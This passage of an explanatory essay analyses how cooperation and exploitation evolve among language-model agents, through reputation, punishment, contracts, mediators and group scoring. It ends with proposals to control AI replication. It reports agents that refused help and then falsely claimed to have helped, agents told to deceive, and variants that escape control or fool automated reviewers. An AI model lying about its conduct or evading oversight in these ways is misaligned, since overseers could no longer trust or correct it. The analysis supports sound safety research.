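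Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and gradually stopped helping the attackers. In another test, where donors could report on their own conduct, agents built on the weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run. The first test included only two attackers, and honest agents might find it much harder to check reports if most of the messages came from one operator's agents.

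The source of a report can also matter. Righi and Takács (2018) found in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that, on simulated networks, reputation worked better when agents relied on information from closed triads, in which two partners share a third, than when they took it from anywhere. Direct reciprocity outperformed both as long as agents had unlimited memory for their own partners.

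Even accurate records fail if an exploiter can take a new name. Suppose an exploiter can receive help *n* times under one name before other agents learn its record. It collects *nb*, while an honest agent nets *n*(*b* − *c*) over the same period, so changing names is unprofitable only if a new name costs more than *nc*. With *c* = 1 and reports that take five rounds to spread, a new name must cost more than 5 units. A platform could charge this as a fee or require newcomers to help others before receiving help. The cost would be minor for agents that stay for hundreds of rounds, but a serious burden in a population whose members are replaced every few rounds.

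Copying creates the same problem even when nobody intends to deceive. If an operator copies a profitable exploiter and registers the copy under a fresh name, the copy uses the same strategy without the original's record. Attaching reputations to owners or lines of descent would prevent this, provided owners can't easily re-register under new names.

### Leaving and exclusion

Agents that can leave a bad partner don't need to punish it. Suppose cooperators stay together and earn *b* − *c* per round, while an exploiter gains *b* from each new partner, loses that partner and then needs *s* rounds to find another. The exploiter earns less per round than a cooperator if *s* exceeds *c*/(*b* − *c*). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the search must take more than half a round. If the benefit is only 1.25 times the cost, it must take more than four rounds. Partner choice therefore works poorly on a large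 platform where exploiters can find new trusting partners within seconds, unless their reputations follow them.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) combined reputation with partner choice. Twenty agents ran on GPT-4o mini, some with selfish instructions and some with prosocial ones. They rated themselves and each other, gossiped, and decided which ties to keep. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

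| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperators formed dense clusters and cut off agents with bad reputations. Gossip added little, which may be because about 90% of it was praise in the energy-saving scenario. But exclusion may not explain the whole gain in cooperation. The full system also prompted every agent to consider how others saw it, and a model may cooperate more after that prompt even if agents can't leave their partners. A version with ratings but random partners would separate the two effects.

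Leaving can also do harm. In the experiment by Hishiki and colleagues, the agents that remembered their neighbours' defections scattered and stopped cooperating. An agent that leaves a partner after one accidental defection may lose years of help.

### Kinship

In Hamilton's rule, *r* > *c*/*b*, relatedness (*r*) is how much more likely a partner is than a random agent to share the helper's trait. An operator can create relatedness by choosing which agents work together. If a share *r* of agents work with a copy of themselves and the rest with random partners, a cooperator's probability of having a cooperating partner is higher than a defector's by *r*. Cooperators therefore receive *rb* more from their partners and lose *c* by helping. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, they do better than defectors when more than a third of agents work with a copy.

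Biologists can seldom measure the costs and benefits of helping in animals, but experimenters can set them in a simulation. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved groups of simulated foraging robots and found that their altruism depended on relatedness, cost and benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The agreement is notable because the rule assumes weak selection and additive effects.

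In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, ten robots could push small tokens alone or join others to push large ones. A small token earned one point for the robot that moved it, while a large token earned one point for every robot in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots pushed the large ones together at some disadvantage to themselves. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory evolved to help often when their partners were clones. With unrelated partners, they evolved to avoid helping, and so helped less often than they would have by accident.

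Pairing copies of an agent supports cooperation only if they compete with other teams for places in the next generation. If the operator instead replaces each team's worst member with a copy of its best, a defector always beats cooperators on its own team, and all-cooperator teams gain no extra places from their higher scores. Kinship also gives agents no reason to treat outsiders well, as the kin-focused agents in the hunter-gatherer simulation showed.

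### Fixed neighbourhoods and groups

Fixed neighbourhoods can have a similar effect without anyone arranging the pairs, because copies that settle near their parents form clusters. But the benefit depends on how copying works. Suppose agents in a ring each play the donation game with both neighbours, and a block of cooperators sits next to a block of defectors. Cooperators earn 4 inside their block and 1 at the border, while defectors earn 0 inside their block and 3 at the border.

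Suppose a random agent disappears and its two neighbours compete to fill the place. If the border cooperator disappears, a cooperator earning 4 competes with a defector earning 3. If the border defector disappears, a cooperator earning 1 competes with a defector earning 0. The cooperator earns more in both cases, so the block of cooperators tends to grow. This agrees with Nowak's condition, since *b*/*c* is 3 and each agent has only two neighbours.

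Under a different copying rule, high earners anywhere in the ring are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The border between cooperators and defectors then moves only when one of the two agents beside it is copied. The defector there earns 3 and the cooperator 1, so defectors advance. A larger benefit wouldn't help, because each border agent receives it from exactly one neighbour. Whether a network protects cooperators can therefore depend on the copying rule. The protection also fails if operators place copies at random, which breaks up the clusters, or give every agent many neighbours.

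Group selection depends on copying whole teams. In Nowak's model, a team that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another team disappears. Defectors outreproduce cooperators within mixed teams, but cooperative teams grow and split faster. With *b*/*c* = 3 and ten teams, cooperation can evolve only if teams have fewer than 20 members. Frequent transfers between teams would weaken the effect by bringing defectors into cooperative teams.

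### Punishment

Punishment lowers the exploiter's payoff, but it usually lowers the punisher's too. If 5% of partners defect and the punisher loses 1 unit each time it punishes, an agent that punishes every defector earns 0.05 less per round than a cooperator that leaves punishment to others. This free-riding can make punishers rarer until defectors return. Refusing to help a defector is a sanction that takes less from the agent using it, because the agent keeps what it would have given up by helping. Stern-judging also discourages free-riding on sanctions, since an agent that keeps helping a known defector gets a bad reputation.

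Vallinder and Hughes ran a version of their game in which donors could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents became richer on average, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have caused the gain, or it may have been chance, since Claude's runs varied widely. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in under 2%, and their results changed little.

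Agents can also punish cooperators, and selection by rank may reward this. Suppose two agents compete for the last surviving place, one with 100 units and a more generous one with 110. If the poorer agent spends 11 units to destroy 22 of its rival's, it ends with 89 and its rival with 88. The poorer agent then survives, although both are worse off. An operator could avoid this by allowing sanctions only after a recorded offence, or by copying agents according to a fixed standard so that harming a rival brings no advantage.

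*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that shared a fishery without being told how their actions affected their payoffs. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish a peer, learn from others' results, and propose and vote on a group norm. The first simulations used simple rule-following agents. When punishment was switched off after 15 steps, cooperation collapsed and the fish stock declined faster.

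The study did not repeat that test with language models, so it doesn't show whether punishment helped them. Instead, it tested removing voting, information about peers' success, or both. Societies with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only peer information 18, and those with only voting 27, out of a maximum of 50. When agents started with selfish norms, societies with only voting lasted 38 rounds. Seeing who earned most may have encouraged agents to imitate overharvesters. But the language models did not copy strategies directly, so this is evidence about learning, not selection. Survival is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because a run ended as soon as one agent starved, and some altruistic societies starved by fishing too little.

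### Agents that read each other's code

Readable code can make cooperation stable even between strangers who meet once. For example, a program can cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. When two such programs meet, both cooperate, and an owner who changes one of them to defect only makes the other defect too. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It requires that agents understand the code they read and that this code determines what the partner does.

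Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test how well language models understand such programs. A model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. People had written these programs to play the game, though, not to mislead a reader.

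Agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them over ten rounds, after seeing their opponent's previous code and results. Some were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever an opponent takes a coin of their colour.

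Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would change under replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, pure payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount of income to the other two types.

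These results show that readable code does not by itself protect cooperative agents, though they do not show whether it helps, because there was no comparison with hidden code. After the first round, the programs relied less on the opponent's code and more on the opponent's past behavior. Cooperative agents did worse in the Coin Game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because simple reciprocity is harder to program in the Coin Game. Many real agents would be harder to read than the programs for either game, because their code mostly passes decisions to a language model and reveals little about what the model will decide.

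## Contracts, mediators and rules for who gets copied

A bad reputation deters an exploiter only if other agents act on it. Operators can also change the payoffs directly, by letting agents commit to payments or hand their decisions to a third party before they play. Or they can keep the game the same and change which agents they copy afterwards.

### One game with a contract and with a mediator

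In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and its partner earns 0. In a single encounter, an agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does.

A contract is a binding agreement to make payments that depend on the agents' actions. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. An agent then earns the following:

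| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more in either case, and any payment above 1 would also make it the better choice. Both agents have a reason to sign, because each can expect 2 with the contract and only 1 without it.

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance. For example, a mediator might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, but defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

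| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates independently | Partner defects independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates independently | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects independently | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the partner also delegates. When both delegate, neither can gain by changing its own choice, so mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to delegating alone still earns 1.

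Selection can move a population out of mutual defection. If a share *x* of a large population delegates to the mediator and the rest defect, a delegator earns 1 + *x* on average and a defector earns 1. Delegators therefore spread even when rare, whereas tit-for-tat spreads only above a minimum share. The same calculation applies to agents that sign the contract whenever their partner will and otherwise defect.

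### Six models and four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models would use such arrangements. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two models because it ran both with and without reasoning. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma above and three other games:

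- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 unit or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, both get the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
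- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers combined each game with four mechanisms. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, while under reputation they met random new ones each round and saw records of past play. In both cases, agents saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80% chance of another round. Under mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which one to use for a single game. The models played in every combination three times and made over 50,000 decisions.

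In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection among the six models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
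| Reputation, partner's own games | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning.

Agents cooperated much less when partners changed every round than when they played the same partner repeatedly. They punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, so a good record did little to help a partner. Part of that difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation over time, since agents lacked a history only in the first round. The longer record, which included the games of a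 partner's earlier partners, reduced cooperation further, though longer records had helped Claude's agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. Zhu and colleagues got much more cooperation from public gossip, so the form of the record probably matters a great deal.

Mediators and contracts did better partly because a group needs only one good design. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts outperformed mediators mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

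A contract can also hurt an agent that signs it. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point everyone earns if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The groups earned 88% of the possible gain, so free-riding cannot explain Claude's loss, most of which must have come from payments under the contracts. The wide spread of Claude's results suggests that a single repeat accounts for most of the loss. Even so, an agent that accepts bad terms can lose more than it would to an ordinary defector.

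### Why selection helped

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and applying 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics to the payoffs they had measured. With repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperative outcomes rose to between 90% and 100%. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models, including GPT-4o, were eliminated and payoffs fell further. Because the copying rule was the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that the mechanisms reversed the direction of selection.

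The starting averages were low partly because some models could not use a mechanism well. In the repeated public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, and one such player can undermine cooperation in a group of three. In the populations that selection produced, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.50 points, the full reward for cooperation, while GPT-5.2 would have earned 1.29 and GPT-4o 1.31. As models that used a mechanism poorly became rarer, the others more often met partners they could cooperate with.

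This selection only changed the shares of six existing models, none of which could produce a new variant. A population that kept rewriting its prompts might find contract wording that gets careless partners to sign away their income. Models that accept such terms would then lose share, unless operators kept replacing them with equally trusting ones.

The games also had at most three players. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in groups of any size, but their proofs for mediators and contracts rely on everyone taking part. If 1% of a population always refuses, an agent in a random group of 64 finds all 63 others willing only 53% of the time. Letting the willing members go ahead without the others brings back free-riding. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, where contributions double, a lone refuser in a group of 64 would earn 2.97 while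 each signatory earned 1.97. Cancelling the whole agreement if anyone refuses would cut the refuser's payoff to 1, which deters free-riding but also lets one agent that always refuses block the agreement for everyone else.

### Enforcement and honest mediators

The contract in the worked example assumes that somebody sees every defection and can collect the payment. Suppose a defector has to pay with probability *p*, but a cooperator also has to pay by mistake with probability *e*. If the payment is *t*, cooperating is better when

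(*p* − *e*)*t* > 1.

With *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, the payment must exceed 2 instead of 1. An agent that holds less than this has little to lose by defecting, so a platform would need to take deposits. No payment is large enough if the monitor accuses cooperators as often as defectors.

Contracts also cover only what someone can measure. If two agents agree to pay each other for every checked answer they share, and nobody verifies the checking, both can collect payments for guesses. Selection would then favour agents that exploit the contract's loopholes, much as it favours programs that exploit flaws in a test in Harris's model.

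A mediator has to follow its published plan. One that secretly defects for a favoured client and cooperates for the other leaves the betrayed client with 0. An honest mediator with no competitors could still exploit its position. Agents gain 1 each from mutual cooperation, so it could charge them almost that much and they would still prefer delegating to defecting.

None of these arrangements protects outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that collusion is also cooperation, and two sellers could use a well-enforced contract to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

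### Scoring groups instead of agents

An operator who cannot change the game can still change the rule for which agents get copied. For example, an operator might run two groups of 100 agents, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. Each cooperator pays 1 into its group's fund, which triples the money and divides it equally among all 100 members. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 1, and copies stay in their parent's group.

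| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at start | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Fitness of a defector | 3.7 | 1.3 | – |
| Copies in the next epoch | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Cooperators in the next epoch | 86.8% | 2.5% | 61.5% |

Cooperators lose share within both groups but gain share overall, because the group with more cooperators leaves more copies. In the Price equation, the difference between the groups adds 16 percentage points to the cooperators' overall share, and defection within the groups subtracts 4.5.

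The gain lasts only if something renews the difference between the groups. Without intervention, the share of cooperators peaks at about 73% after three epochs and then declines, because by then nearly everyone descends from group A, where defectors are still spreading. If the operator shuffles all the agents after the first epoch, both groups start the next one with about 61.5% cooperators, and the overall share falls to 51%. Sorting cooperators together or copying whole groups can maintain the difference.

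Operators can remove the loss within groups by giving every member its group's average score. In the example, the cooperators' share would rise to 66% in one epoch. But a free-rider in a good group is then copied as often as the members who did the work. Group scoring can select against free-riders only to the extent that they lower their group's score, and one free-rider barely lowers the score of a large group.

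Suppose the score is a mixture, with weight *s* on the group's average and 1 − *s* on the agent's own earnings. In random groups of *n* agents, contributing costs an agent 1 − 3/*n* and raises the group's average by 2/*n*. Cooperators therefore leave more copies than defectors only if

*s* > (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1).

For selection to favor cooperators over free-riders, at least a third of the score must depend on the group in groups of 4, and at least 97% in groups of 64. An operator who scores teams of 64 by their joint results but gives a 5% bonus for individual income would still select for free-riders. Even with pure group scoring, a cooperator's advantage is only 0.03 in groups of 64, compared with 0.5 in groups of 4, so luck could easily outweigh it.

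Group competition can also favour less demanding forms of cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) analyses a model in which cooperators' effort can vary. The highest long-run payoff sometimes comes from less effort than would be best if everyone cooperated, presumably because less effort gives defectors a smaller advantage inside each group.

### Evolving what agents want

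Group scoring can apply to part of an agent while individual scoring applies to the rest. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) with agents that learned by trial and error. Groups of five collected apples in two simulated worlds. In Harvest, apples grew back only if others remained nearby. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, work that earned them no reward.

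Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a small reward network that added a bonus or penalty to the points it earned. The reward network could respond to how well the other players had recently done or expected to do. During its life, each agent learned from the combined reward, while the reward networks evolved over a longer period. Evolutionary theory predicts that altruistic rewards will not spread if each agent carries its own reward network and meets partners at random, because altruism leaves the altruists themselves worse off.

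Wang and colleagues therefore drew one reward network for each game and gave it to all five players. They scored the network by the group's total points and each policy by the points of the agent that used it. Because all the players in a game had the same social motives, a selfish reward network could not profit from altruistic ones in the same group. The researchers report that this solved both dilemmas without hand-designed motives.

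They also tried matching cooperative agents with one another, which required a measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup, they used the time an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its score fell below the group's average, although an agent that is bad at finding apples would also rank highly. They acknowledge that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available.

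An operator could apply the shared-network idea to language-model agents by giving every agent on a team the same instructions for treating teammates, and selecting those instructions by the team's results. This works only if the operator controls every agent on the team. If agents have different owners, one owner can replace the shared instructions with instructions to act selfishly and exploit the rest of the team.

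In later work, agents arrange the sharing themselves. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists the evolved motives alongside newer methods in which agents exchange rewards or hold shares in one another's rewards. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), from DeepMind, describes agents that learn to share rewards by reducing a measure of the group's inefficiency, with better results for every agent in several dilemmas. Like contracts, these methods depend on someone making sure that the transfers happen.

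### Control over copying

Some proposals would regulate copying itself. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, proposes to "gate replication", treat variants of a model as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. These measures correspond roughly to Lewontin's conditions. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that people would have to approve any deployment or self-hosting, reviewers would trace where adapters and merged models came from, and routine tests would put deceptive models at a disadvantage. The researchers also support licences, staged releases and audits.

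Rana and Singh think regulators need a reproducible way to decide when such controls should apply. Existing reviews mostly concern a system's purpose and abilities. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" based on their five properties of a potential lineage. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory during a single run and can also update its underlying model. A review before release would not cover changes the agent makes afterward.

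Under the proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges and reward models. They could release only agents that cannot acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves unsupervised. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer can revoke, and it would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. The lineage records would also let reputations follow lines of descent and let researchers check whether agents with a harmful trait leave more copies than others.

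Most of these thresholds are prohibitions rather than quantities. A numerical threshold could use a measure from epidemiology, the average number of further unapproved copies that each unapproved copy makes. If that average were 0.8, one escaped agent and its descendants would total about five before the line died out, whereas at 1.2 the line could grow until it ran out of computers. The average would have to be measured again after release, because variants that copy themselves more successfully would become more common and raise it.

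The work needed for human approval depends on how fast a population turns over. If an operator with 1,000 agents replaces 10% of them every hour, it makes 2,400 copies a day. If each review took an hour, this would require 300 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing each new variant once, instead of every copy, would take far less work if most copies are identical, but not if a language model rewrites every prompt. Automated reviewers would be cheaper still, but selection would then favour variants that can fool them.

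Approval also doesn't prevent harm that the approver doesn't check for. A person who checked only profit would have approved the agents that gave wrong answers in the arithmetic market. Shutdown tests can miss rare failures, as Müller and colleagues warned in their reply to Boudry.

The hardest part is enforcing these rules. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", because anything less would favor agents that escape control. But nobody can recall model weights that are already public, and requiring signatures stops an unsigned agent only if the computers it reaches refuse to run it. Large cloud companies could refuse unsigned agents more easily than the owners of private machines could. Firms that follow costly rules may also lose business to firms in countries without them.

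Müller and colleagues reply that waiting could be worse. They note that scientists knew the possible routes by which new animal diseases could reach people before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. But that knowledge did not lead to strict enough rules in time, so the comparison also shows the political difficulty. Partial controls may still be worthwhile for ordinary exploitation. An operator can keep lineage records and refuse to copy known cheats on its own platform without waiting for a worldwide system.
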